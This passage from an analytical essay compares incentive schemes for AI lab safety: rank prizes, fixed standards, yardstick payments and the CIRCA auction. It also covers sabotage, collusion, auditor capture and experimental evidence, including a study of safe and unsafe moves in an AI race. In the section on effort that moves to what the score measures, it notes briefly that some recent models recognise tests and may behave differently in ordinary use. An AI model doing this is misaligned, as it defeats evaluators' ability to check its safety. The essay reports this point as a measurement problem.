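For repeated effort, the improvement bonus is therefore no better than the prize for first place. It works better for lasting gains, such as a safeguard the lab can use in all its later models, because the higher score carries over to the next year. Even then, the lab earns the bonus for the gain only once, whereas under the two-step standard the gain helps the lab every year.

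Under the two-step standard, the laggard's incentive falls as it moves up from the lower step, but stays at or above 0.13 until the laggard reaches the higher step. The leader also has an incentive of 0.20. However, the leader collects the lower bonus almost every year without extra effort, and the sponsor has to set the lower step close to the laggard's present level, which may be well below what anyone would call safe.

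### Standards computed from rivals' results

A sponsor can avoid the ratchet effect by judging each lab against its rivals' scores instead of its own past scores. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed this method for regulating monopolies, which have little reason to cut costs if the regulator lets them charge more when their costs are high. Under his scheme, the price a firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms, so a firm that cuts its own costs keeps the savings. In equilibrium, each firm cuts its costs by the efficient amount. Shleifer noted that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals in a very similar way.

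A sponsor could pay each lab 1 for every point by which its safety score exceeds its rivals' average, and charge it 1 for every point by which it falls short. A laggard then gains 1 from each extra point however far behind it is, because the payment depends on the size of the gap and not only on who is ahead. As in a tournament, a shock that moves all scores equally doesn't change the payments. The sponsor has to leave a lab's own score out of the average it must beat. If five labs compete and the average includes all of them, each extra point raises the lab's own target by a fifth of a point, and the incentive falls to 0.8.

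If the sponsor instead pays a fixed bonus to any lab that beats its rivals' average, the size of the margin doesn't affect the bonus. With two labs, this is exactly a tournament, and a lab that is far behind has almost no incentive to try. A standard set by the best performer, as in Japan's Top Runner programme for appliances, is even harder for a laggard to meet.

A laggard under payment by points would owe money every year, and might leave the scheme if it could. Shleifer's method can also adjust for differences between firms that the regulator can observe, so a sponsor could ask less of a small lab than of a large one. But the adjustment should cover only differences that a lab can't control. If the sponsor made allowances for a small safety team, a lab could lower its target by dismissing safety staff.

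*Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) models a regulator that cannot see how productive each firm is but learns something by comparing firms. The comparison lets it demand more effort and higher quality than if it regulated each firm alone. The best policy in the model still allows less productive firms to work less efficiently and provide lower quality, because quality costs them more. This may suit hospitals, whose patients can go elsewhere, but it is harder to defend for AI labs, since a catastrophe would also harm people who had never used the lab's models.

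*Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* shows that it makes no difference whether a regulator can commit to long-term contracts if the firms face some competition and their private information is correlated. This favours comparing AI labs with their rivals, because few governments can credibly promise to keep safety rules unchanged for years.

The main weakness of a yardstick is collusion. If all labs cut their safety effort by the same amount, every payment stays the same and every lab saves money. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* describes an experiment based on the idea that firms are more likely to collude when competing would earn them little. According to *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017), adding more firms of equal size may make collusion easier in theory, and its laboratory experiment suggested an even stronger effect. Differences in size make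 collusion harder in theory. A fixed minimum would limit the damage, because the labs could not agree to fall below it.

### An auction that rewards half the labs

Bornstein and colleagues propose a scheme specifically for AI that combines a minimum standard with a contest. They first called it SIRA, a safety-incentivized regulatory auction. In a revised version, they renamed it CIRCA and wrote about compliance instead of safety.

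The regulator announces a minimum level of compliance, and each lab decides how much to spend on reaching or exceeding it. The regulator bars any model that falls short and pairs the rest at random. In each pair, the lab with the more compliant model earns a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review. The losing lab may still sell its model but, as in any all-pay auction, does not get its spending back.

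With a minimum standard alone, a lab spends exactly enough to pass if selling its model is worth more than that, and otherwise does not apply. The premium gives it a reason to spend more. Labs differ in how much they value the premium, and each knows only its own value, v. In equilibrium, labs with higher values spend more, so a lab's chance of winning is the share of participating labs with lower values. If a lab spends enough to overtake another 1% of them, it gains 1% of v on average. It stops when overtaking more labs would cost more than that. Adding up these steps from the lowest value gives the equilibrium:

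spending = cost of the minimum + the integral of z × f(z) from 0 to v

Here f is the density of premium values among participating labs, and z runs over the values below the lab's own.

For example, suppose meeting the minimum standard costs 0.5 and no lab's total value from sales and the premium can exceed 1. In the paper's simplest case, total values are spread evenly, and the premium's share of a lab's total is equally likely to be anything from zero to a half. A lab that values sales at 0.46 would not apply under the minimum standard alone. If it also values the premium at 0.24, it spends 0.58 in the auction and wins the premium 67% of the time. Its expected gain is 0.04, so it takes part, and the auction thus raises both participation and spending.

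The auction has little effect on a lab that barely passes. A lab that values sales at 0.55 and the premium at 0.05 spends only 0.0035 above the minimum and wins 14% of the time. Random pairing gives such a lab a better chance than a single prize would, because it may meet another weak lab. If six labs have a known order, moving up one place raises a lab's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, wherever it ranks. However, the lab in last place can never win, and the second-safest gets nothing whenever it meets the safest. In the earlier four-lab example, where luck also affects scores, pairing labs at random and giving each winner half the pool would give every lab an incentive of 0.08, about the same as prizes for first and second place.

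### What the auction's reported gains depend on

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a minimum standard alone. These figures come from a simulation in which they gave 100,000 labs random values and assumed that each would follow the equilibrium, so they show what the theory predicts and do not test whether companies would behave this way. The 20% is an increase in spending on compliance, and compliance itself may rise by less if each improvement costs more than the one before.

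The gain depends on how much the minimum costs. In the evenly spread case, the equilibrium formula implies average extra spending of 19% of the minimum when the minimum costs 0.25, 12% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.75. The formula assumes that every lab whose total value exceeds the cost of the minimum takes part. But a lab just above that level would expect to lose money by taking part, because it might not win the premium, so a lab's actual rivals would differ from those in the formula.

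Bornstein and colleagues compare a rule that pays premiums with one that pays none. The premium averages a quarter of a lab's total value, so a lab with $400 billion at stake would on average be competing for a premium worth $100 billion. A fairer comparison would give the same number of premiums under a different rule. In the same model, with a minimum that costs 0.5, the regulator could offer the premium to every lab that meets a second standard costing 0.68. Half the participants would meet it, and average spending would rise by 0.09, compared with 0.06 in the auction. But to set the second standard, the regulator has to know roughly how much labs value the premium, which it does not need to know in the auction.

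The model also has no laggards in the usual sense, because a given level of compliance costs every lab the same, and labs differ only in what they stand to gain. If one lab's costs were twice everyone else's, its total value would in effect be halved, to at most 0.5. If the minimum cost 0.5, that lab would not take part, wherever it fell in the range of values. The premium can bring in a lab for which meeting the minimum is almost worthwhile, but not one for which it is far from worthwhile.

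In the paper's mathematical model, safety is a single number that always rises with spending. The revised paper supports this assumption with an experiment on image classifiers that guess a person's gender. As the share of training images from the minority racial group rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. This is reasonable evidence that buying better data can make a small classifier fairer. It is little evidence that spending reliably reduces deception or help with cyberattacks in a frontier model, where nobody can yet buy a known amount of safety. An AI model may also improve on one danger while getting worse on another, and the regulator would then have to decide how to weigh the two before judging which of two models was safer.

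The regulator must also be able to measure that number. The model assumes that labs and the regulator test on the same kind of data, and that the lab that spends more always wins. Bornstein and colleagues leave a realistic testing procedure to future work, but suggest that labs could give the regulator access to their models, backed by audits and the threat of legal action. If the auctions were repeated, labs could resubmit improved models. The paper finds that a lab would then have a reason to enter a model before it was fully trained, since losing carries no penalty.

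## Gaming, sabotage and withheld safety research under each rule

In the models so far, a lab can improve its chance of a safety reward only by gambling or by putting in more safety effort. Real labs can also withhold useful findings from their rivals, agree with them to put in less effort, or raise their scores without reducing risk.

### Why a ranking discourages sharing

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, studied workers who can damage each other's results. He defined sabotage as any costly action by one worker that lowers another's output, according to the survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), *Sabotage in Contests*. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, used a model largely based on his. Each worker's output is the worker's own effort, minus the rival's sabotage, plus luck. Taking a point off the rival's output improves a worker's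 chance of winning as much as adding a point to their own. Equal workers therefore add sabotage until its marginal cost equals

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

A larger prize or a more accurate score increases both effort and sabotage, because the same expression determines the two. Lazear concluded that employers who pay by relative performance should narrow the pay gap somewhat. If effort costs half its square and sabotage costs three times as much as the same amount of effort, the best pay gap is half what it would be if nobody could sabotage. In Tachibanaki and Takeuchi's model, workers destroy more than they produce if sabotage costs less than effort.

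Refusing to help a rival has the same effect on the ranking as sabotage, and it's much harder to punish. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of Microsoft, which used to rank employees against each other. Some withheld information from colleagues to stop them from getting ahead.

A lab faces this choice when it has developed a safety method that would also work for its rivals. It does better by withholding the method if

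prize × fall in its chance of winning > its other gains from publishing

The other gains might include goodwill and easier recruitment. Suppose two labs have equal expected scores, with the usual noise, and if one publishes its research, the other's score rises by 1 point. If there is a standard, it is set at the labs' original expected score.

| Rule | Chance of the reward if the lab withholds | Chance if it publishes |
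|---|---|---|
| Prize for first place | 50% | 24% |
| Prize for first place, if the winner passes | 38% | 21% |
| Bonus for each lab that passes | 50% | 50% |

The strict combined rule keeps nearly two-thirds of the tournament's incentive to withhold safety research. With five equal labs, publishing a method that adds a point to every rival's score cuts the publisher's chance of first place from 20% to 5%. Labs with nearly equal scores lose the most by publishing. A lab 3 points ahead of its only rival still wins 92% of the time after publishing, down from 98%.

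Under a fixed standard, the rival's gain does not reduce the publisher's reward if that reward is a bonus that every passing lab receives, but it does if the reward is permission to sell. Suppose a lab has passed, its rival has a 50% chance of passing, and two sellers would split the market equally. The lab's expected market share is 75%, but it falls to 58% if the lab publishes a method that raises the rival's chance to 84%. A threshold for market access can therefore discourage sharing too. So can the capability race, since a rival with better safeguards may be able to release its next model sooner.

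A sponsor could remove a ranking's penalty for publishing safety research by giving the publisher as many extra points as each rival gains from it, so that no lab's place changes. But those gains are hard to estimate, and labs would have a reason to exaggerate how useful their publications were.

Evidence from workplaces supports the theory. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 1998 survey by Drago and Garvey, who found that Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. In an experiment in Ghana, Grosch et al. (2022) compared a competition with a threshold payment. When the pay gap between winners and losers was large, people cooperated less after the competition, and winners accounted for most of the drop. The participants were individuals rather than companies, but a safety sponsor has to make a similar comparison.

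Active sabotage is harder to judge in AI than in an office. In an experiment that IZA World of Labor describes, participants stuffed envelopes and counted each other's output. Tournament pay led to more output than piece rates when participants could not falsify the counts, and less when they could. A lab that tests a rival's model could similarly exaggerate its faults. But if it publishes a real fault, users benefit even if the lab's motive was to move up the ranking. Chowdhury and Gürtler found that most sabotage targets the most able contestant, which suggests that the safety leader would attract the most such scrutiny.

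### When all the labs agree to do little

Labs can collude under a ranking, as they can under a yardstick. In the two-lab tournament with a prize of 1, each lab's effort is 0.28, which costs it about 0.04. If both made no effort, each would still win half the time and save that cost.

Either lab could gain about 0.04 for a year by cheating on such an agreement. If the other noticed and went back to competing, the lab that cheated would lose about 0.04 in every later year. The agreement can therefore last if both labs value next year's money at least half as much as this year's. It is harder to sustain if a lab that loses can't tell whether its rival cheated or was lucky.

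It therefore matters whether contestants can watch each other. In *Social preferences and the response to incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul found that the average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates than under relative pay. Under relative pay, workers held back partly to avoid hurting their colleagues, especially friends. The researchers found that workers did this only when they could monitor each other, so altruism alone does not explain it. But in two experiments by Hannan, Towry and Zhang, described in Goizueta Business School's *Tournament strategies*, letting contestants observe each other could lead either to collusion or to harder competition.

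Large companies have colluded on a matter of public safety. In July 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen Group €875 million for colluding on diesel emissions technology. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), the Commission's antitrust chief said that five German carmakers had the technology to make diesel cars cleaner than the law required, and colluded to limit its use. JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021) reports that the carmakers held frequent technical meetings between 2009 and 2014. They agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides, which reduced each one's uncertainty about what the others would do.

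That agreement concerned what the carmakers would do beyond the legal limit. By analogy, labs under a combined rule could collude to weaken the contest for the extra reward, but each would still have to meet the minimum. A fixed bonus gives labs less reason to collude over effort than a contest does, because a lab that reduces its effort lowers its own chance of passing, regardless of what its rivals do. The labs might still work together to get the standard lowered.

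### Passing a standard without becoming safer

Under a fixed threshold, a lab earns the whole bonus for crossing the threshold and nothing more for scoring higher. If labs can predict their scores accurately, those scores should bunch just above the threshold. Some of this bunching is honest, because the labs have done exactly what the regulator asked. The rest may come from how someone measured or reported the results.

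Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how large the second part can be. Industrial plants had to submit an audit every year, and they chose and paid their own auditors. According to a research summary by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just inside the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have been more likely to attract the regulator's attention. Some plants paid as little as $200 to $300 for a report, and the usual price was often below the cost of taking the readings.

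*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants that changed these incentives for half of them. The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool and had a second team recheck a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Because the researchers made all the changes as one package, they could not tell how much each contributed.

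AI labs can also influence the people who assess them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. They recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking those a company has selected. However, they think the strictest audits, which could rule out significant deception by a company, are not yet technically possible.

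A lab can raise its score as effectively by choosing among tests as by choosing an auditor. Suppose a lab's expected score is 1 point below the standard, so it passes a single test 16% of the time. If it can take five accepted tests with independent noise and submit only the best result, it passes 58% of the time. This distorts a ranking less if every lab has the same choice, because all the scores rise together.

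A lab can also lobby to change the standard. Lowering it by 1 point would raise the same lab's chance of passing from 16% to 50%, as would a 1-point improvement in safety. If lobbying is cheaper than safety effort, the lab will prefer to lobby. When the reward is market access, a safety leader may lobby for a higher standard, since that could keep rivals out. A ranking has no pass mark, but somebody has to decide how much each kind of safety counts, and every lab would want more weight on whatever it does best.

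Good results can also lead a regulator to raise the standard, which gives labs a reason to hold back. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which workers restricted their output because they expected employers to demand more later or cut their pay. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers introduced competition in the labour market, whether conditions favoured workers or firms. A lab that answers to one national regulator cannot switch regulators the way a worker can switch employers, unless it can move abroad.

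The ratchet is weaker if the regulator applies one standard to all labs. Suppose each year's standard is the average of the previous year's scores. With five labs, an extra point for one lab raises next year's standard by only a fifth of a point. If the lab values next year's money at 90% of this year's, it loses 18% of its incentive for work that it has to repeat every year, compared with 90% under the improvement bonus. However, all five labs would gain by holding back together, so collusion becomes a problem again when the common standard depends on their results.

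### Effort that moves to what the score measures

A lab may honestly improve its score and still become less safe if it takes the effort from work the score doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides attention among several tasks, so that a stronger reward for one draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and in some cases a fixed wage is best. They gave the example of paying teachers by test results, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

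A lab can fairly easily measure the share of known attacks that its safeguards block, but it is much harder to measure whether a model would deceive its users in a situation nobody has tried. Either reward rule may therefore lead labs to move researchers from studying deception to blocking known attacks.

Both rules can pull effort away from unmeasured safety research, but they differ in when that pull eases. In a tournament, two labs with equal scores always gain from another point. Under a fixed standard, a lab 2 points above the threshold gains very little from another point, so it loses little by returning to unmeasured work. The pull is stronger for a lab right at the threshold, which gains more from another point than equal labs do in a tournament for the same prize. A modest standard that most labs pass comfortably may therefore protect unmeasured research better than a close tournament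 does, although it also does less to improve measured work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested two remedies besides weaker rewards. The first is to restrict competing activities or make them less attractive. Capability research competes most with safety work for a lab's computing power, so limits on the capability race could increase safety effort that nobody can score. The second is to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A government could reward labs for test results and pay independent researchers fixed grants to study the dangers that tests miss.

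Even the measured part has become less reliable, because some recent models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use. If all models did this equally well, a ranking would still put them in the right order, but a fixed threshold would pass models that should fail. If more capable models recognise tests more often, the ranking would also be skewed, in favour of the lab with the most capable models. Neither rule gives a lab a reason to correct the problem, because doing so would lower its score.

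### What labs have shared, and why

People who favour competition on safety can reply that labs have copied each other's practices and sometimes helped each other. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. If a lab gains reputation by introducing a practice first, it competes by publishing, and it already receives informally the extra credit for publication that a sponsor might add to a ranking.

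Labs have also worked together directly. In a 2025 pilot exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. In March of that year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information. Felstead lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum also runs a fund for independent safety research.

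These cases show that rivals can cooperate, but several motives could explain them. A company learns little about a rival's next model by testing a released one, and both companies can present the exercise as a sign of responsibility. Sharing information about a threat may protect every lab, since one company's disaster could bring stricter rules for all. Felstead notes that very few details of the forum's sharing arrangement are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share methods when doing so would lose them a lead. The labs also cooperated without a large formal prize for ranking first, and a prize worth billions of dollars could outweigh the goodwill they now get from sharing.

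A lab may keep a method to itself because of antitrust concerns rather than rivalry. Felstead reports that labs worry working together could bring antitrust scrutiny, and that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. An agreement to pause development, for instance, might look like an agreement to restrict output. A competitor-contingent pledge could raise the same concern.

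The car case gives regulators reason for caution, because the carmakers colluded in the kind of technical meetings that safety cooperation also needs. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* explains that EU law can permit rivals to cooperate on environmental goals if the cooperation helps competition and is not a cover for a cartel. A similar rule for AI could let labs exchange test methods and incident reports but forbid them to agree to do no more than the law requires.

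## Controlled experiments on rank rewards, fixed standards and AI races

In theory, a contestant who is far behind has little reason to try for first place. Experimenters can test this by giving people known costs and prizes and recording how hard they try.

### Equal and unequal players in the laboratory

*Tournaments and Piece Rates* (Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, 1987) reports the first laboratory test of Lazear and Rosen's theory. Participants represented their effort by choosing a number from a table in which higher numbers cost more, and the experimenters added a random number to represent luck. In the tournament, participants were paired, and the one with the higher total won the larger prize. Other participants earned a piece rate. Average effort was the same under both schemes, but it varied more in the tournament. This variation matters for AI safety because the least careful lab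 may do most of the harm, even if the average lab is careful.

Bull and colleagues also gave some players higher costs than their opponents, and these disadvantaged players tried harder than the theory predicted. This counts against the strict theory, but the disadvantage may still have discouraged them. The theory already predicts low effort from players with high costs, so they could exceed the prediction and still try less than they would against an equal.

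*Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action* (Schotter and Weigelt, 1992) tested two ways of helping disadvantaged players in a contest. An equal opportunity rule, which removes a bias in the contest, raised everyone's effort. Affirmative action, which favours players with higher costs, always benefited those players, but its effect on effort depended on the size of their disadvantage, and effort rose when the disadvantage was severe. A handicap that favours a lagging lab works like affirmative action, so this result supports using one when the gap is large.

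Sheremeta's overview found wide support for the discouragement effect, but some people also give up when nobody is behind. Sheremeta's survey with Emmanuel Dechenaux and Dan Kovenock reports that in contests with a prize for the winner, it is common for some contestants to make very little effort and others a great deal.

### Competing for first place or to avoid last place

This split appeared clearly in *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last* (Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2015), in which 216 students in Innsbruck competed for 20 rounds in groups of three or six, with new opponents each round. All members of a group had the same costs, and luck could add or subtract up to 44 points. Some groups had a higher payment for first place, some had a lower payment for last place, and some had both. The researchers chose the payments so that, in theory, every student would choose an effort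 of 73 and earn the same on average under all three schemes.

In groups of six, students chose about 11 points more effort when they had to avoid last place than when they competed for first, and about 20 points more when they had both incentives. In groups of three, the differences were 8 and 10 points, and adding the top prize to the last-place penalty made no significant difference.

In contests among six students with a prize only for first place, many students chose an effort between 1 and 10, and many others chose between 81 and 90. The penalty for last place almost eliminated the very low choices, but it also discouraged very high ones. Students competing only for first place did not get better with practice at choosing the effort that would have earned them the most.

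The payments help to explain why so many students gave up. Suppose five students in a group of six choose 73. With a prize only for first place, the sixth can expect to earn 60 units by also choosing 73 and 59 by doing nothing. With a penalty for last place instead, doing nothing reduces expected earnings from 60 units to 5.

For labs of similar ability, these results favour penalising the worst over rewarding only the best. No student started with a disadvantage, so the results do not cover the case where one lab is far behind the rest and such a penalty should work badly.

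Other experiments have varied how many contestants win. Dutcher and colleagues cite two in which effort was highest when half the contestants won. Lim et al. (2009) ran a field experiment on fundraisers in which several equal prizes drew more effort than one large prize with the same total prize money. Giving larger prizes to higher ranks had no further effect. A contest that half the entrants win resembles a standard that half of them meet, except that each contestant's target still depends on how the others perform.

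### Fruit pickers under prizes and under a threshold

*Individual incentives and workers' contracts* (Choudhary, Gabriel and Rickman, 2020) compared rank-based prizes with a threshold bonus on a citrus farm in Pakistan. The 72 pickers earned a basic 150 rupees a day, about $1.45. For two weeks, the top three pickers in a group also won daily prizes of 150, 100 and 75 rupees, and the researchers displayed the winners' names on a board. For the next two weeks, a bonus of a quarter of a rupee for every kilo picked above 600 kg a day replaced the prizes. A picker who reached 1,200 kg would earn as much as a first-prize winner.

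Thirty of the pickers had long-term contracts and had already worked together. They picked 88 kg an hour when they competed for prizes and 104 kg under the threshold scheme. The other 42 had joined for a single season and did not know each other's abilities as well. They picked 91 kg an hour when they competed for prizes and 86 kg under the threshold scheme, a difference that could be due to chance.

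Among the long-term workers, those at the 10th percentile of output picked about half as much under the prizes as under the threshold scheme. At the 25th percentile the drop was about a third, and above the 75th there was no clear difference. Because the best workers kept up their output, it is unlikely that the whole group had agreed to work less.

Choudhary and colleagues think the long-term workers soon realised who would keep winning, and that the slower ones then stopped trying. Long-term workers tended to pick less the further they had fallen behind the previous day's winner. The researchers found no such pattern among the seasonal workers. Frontier labs watch each other closely, which makes them more like the long-term workers in this respect. If the comparison holds, a safety tournament might discourage the weakest labs more as the labs learned about each other.

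In the experiment, the prizes always came first and no group stayed on basic pay for comparison, so practice or a change in conditions might explain some of the improvement. But the seasonal workers did not improve, which makes a cause common to both groups less likely.

It is also unclear why the threshold motivated the slowest workers. The researchers based the 600 kg threshold on the most that individual pickers had collected before the experiment. Multiplying average hours by average hourly output gives only about 465 kg a day for a typical picker under the threshold scheme, so the slowest were probably far from earning the bonus. They may have worked harder because the daily announcement of winners had stopped, rather than because the new target was within reach.

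Choudhary and colleagues cite similar results from an Indian programme to reduce child malnutrition. Singh and Masters (2018) found that payments proportional to results produced larger and more lasting gains than a prize for the winner, because less able workers put in less effort under the prize.

### Students graded against a fixed scale or each other

Marinakis, in *Tournaments and Piece Rates under Limited Liability, Liquidity Constraints and Peer Effects*, compared two grading methods in two economics classes with 82 students in total. The students did eight multiple-choice homework assignments, which counted for 40% of their final grade. For the first four, one class earned 4 points for each correct answer. The other class started from 75 points and gained or lost points for each answer above or below the class average. The classes then swapped methods.

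Like yardstick payments, this relative method bases rewards on the size of the margin, so it should not discourage laggards. But when both methods gave 4 points per answer, scores were about 6% lower under relative grading. When Marinakis raised the relative reward to 6 and then 8 points per answer, scores were 6.5% and 7.5% lower than under the fixed scale. With a relative reward of 2 points per answer, they were 13% higher.

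Marinakis suggests that students held back to avoid lowering their friends' grades. But the reward rose from 2 to 8 points in the same order in both classes, so students might instead have grown tired of relative grading. The results also depend on giving more weight to questions that separated strong students from weak ones. With unweighted scores, only the 6-point version differed significantly from the fixed scale.

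Under relative grading, the 20 students in each class with the weakest exam results did significantly worse on homework, while the 20 with the strongest did not. The weak students may have been discouraged, but Marinakis thinks the strong students had stopped sharing their answers. If so, the weak students may have worked as hard as before but had fewer answers to copy. Labs that stopped sharing in the same way would be withholding methods that prevent accidents.

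Wu and Roe's finding that people worked harder under fixed standards supports the same conclusion. But Marinakis notes that economists sometimes use "fixed performance standard" for pay that rises with each unit of output. The farm and classroom schemes also paid for each extra unit, rather than giving a single bonus for passing. These experiments are therefore better evidence against paying by rank than for paying by pass or fail.

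### Telling people their rank without paying for it

A ranking can change effort even when no money depends on it. In *First-place loving and last-place loathing* (Gill, Kissová and colleagues, 2015), participants earned a flat wage for a repeated task, in sessions of 17 people. Those who learned their own rank after each round, but not the others' scores, worked about 20% harder on average than those who received no ranking.

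The researchers broke ties at random so they could compare people who had done equally well but received different ranks. This separated the effect of rank from that of ability, since people who come first may work harder in the next round simply because they are good at the task. Coming first raised effort in the next round to 21% above the average for people who received rankings, and coming last raised it to 13% above. Effort was lowest after ranking 9th or 10th, at more than 10% below that average, but still higher than without any ranking. Announcing the ranks publicly rather than telling each person privately made no significant difference.

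The slow pickers on the farm reacted to losing in the opposite way. They had seen the same people win day after day and had money at stake. The laboratory participants did not know how far behind they were, and coming last could hurt only their pride. This suggests that a safety ranking could motivate the last-placed AI lab if it has a realistic chance of moving up. The labs in the middle might then need the most encouragement, although a ranking of five labs has few middle places.

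### A contest between shops

Most experiments have individuals compete, but Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Prize Spread and Noise in Elimination Tournaments*, ran a contest between shops in a Dutch chain that sold music, films and games. They analysed 124 shops randomly assigned to take part and 62 randomly assigned not to. The participating shops competed in groups of four with similar past results. Shops with the highest average number of products per customer won bonuses for their staff, and the top two in each group went on to a second four-week round. A full-time employee could win between €17.50 and €87.50 in total.

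The contest raised the average number of products per customer by about 1.5%. As the theory predicts, luck weakened the effect, which was about 2.4% in the shops whose past results had varied least and zero in the quarter of shops whose results had varied most. If safety scores are mostly noise, labs may likewise see little point in trying to improve them.

Sales revenue hardly changed, although the estimate is imprecise. Delfgaauw and colleagues suggest that staff may have pushed cheap items or turned away customers who wanted only one product. A lab could similarly raise its safety score without making its models safer.

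The shops in each group had similar records, so this contest provides little evidence about laggards. *Dynamic Incentive Effects of Relative Performance Pay* (Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues, 2010) gives a hint from an earlier experiment at the same chain. According to Choudhary and colleagues, it found that learning of poor results partway through a contest made the final results worse.

### Safe and unsafe moves in an AI race

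Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a capability race with no separate reward for safety. They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and paired them, with each person acting as a company in a technology race.

In each round, each player chose to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A Safe move took a player forward one step, while an Unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

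A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, but a player who lost faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time under the 60% cap had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table shows each player's expected earnings in a nine-round race (the average length under these rules) and how often participants played Unsafe from the second round on.

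| Cap on the risk | Earnings if both always play Safe | Earnings if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe moves by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Under the 90% cap, two players who always chose Unsafe would lose most of what they could have earned by both playing Safe. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Under the 10% cap, two players would earn slightly more if both chose Unsafe than if both chose Safe.

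Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to play Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected a player's taste for risk, which they measured by offering a choice of six gambles, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. The results supported neither hypothesis.

They added the 10% cap later, after seeing that people did not behave as their model predicted. Unsafe moves were significantly more common under this cap than under the others. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the summary statistics and effect sizes agree with the table above.) However, 69% of the participants under the 10% cap were South African, compared with 23% under the 60% cap and 43% under the 90% cap. The difference in unsafe moves was not significant in regressions that controlled for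 nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

### Did falling behind make players less safe?

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that they chose what to test after seeing the results of their planned tests. Such findings are more likely than findings predicted in advance to be flukes.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the main regressions, their odds of choosing it were then roughly twice as high. But some pairs may have been more inclined than others to play Unsafe throughout. The researchers had planned in advance to use a type of regression that allows for such differences. In that analysis, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

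The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker. It comes from two full regressions that differ only in whether they control for the player's first move. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe in the regression with that control (p = 0.048) and 21% lower odds in the one without it (p = 0.113). Only the first estimate is significant at the 5% level, and only just.

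The pattern also depends on the player's own last move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the odds of playing Unsafe again were about a fifth *higher* for each step of lead, according to the regression that includes the first move. Simpler regressions that estimate one effect of position across all situations also show slightly more Unsafe play by players who were ahead, but neither estimate is significant at the 5% level.

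The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development goes well beyond the data. The experiment found an association that was significant in one of two full regressions and held only for players who had just played Safe.

The design also makes it hard to tell how a player's position in the race affects their choices. A player gains half a step on a rival by playing Unsafe while the rival plays Safe, so the players in front tend to be those who favour Unsafe. This could hide a real tendency for people to take more risks when they fall behind. Researchers could test for this by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

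Even if that experiment confirmed the effect, the cause might not be the "fear of falling behind" that Fernández Domingos and Han suggest. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose would earn 1.4 units more per round by playing Unsafe, at no risk. Laggards in the noisy version of Armstrong and colleagues' model take less care for a similar reason.

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they never varied it. Every participant had one rival and played for the same prize. To show that competition itself made play less safe, they would have needed some participants to play alone or for a smaller prize. They also built a model of how strategies spread through a population, and it reproduces the differences between the caps. The model is not independent evidence, because they designed it around these results and fitted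 it to them.

### From students and fruit pickers to companies

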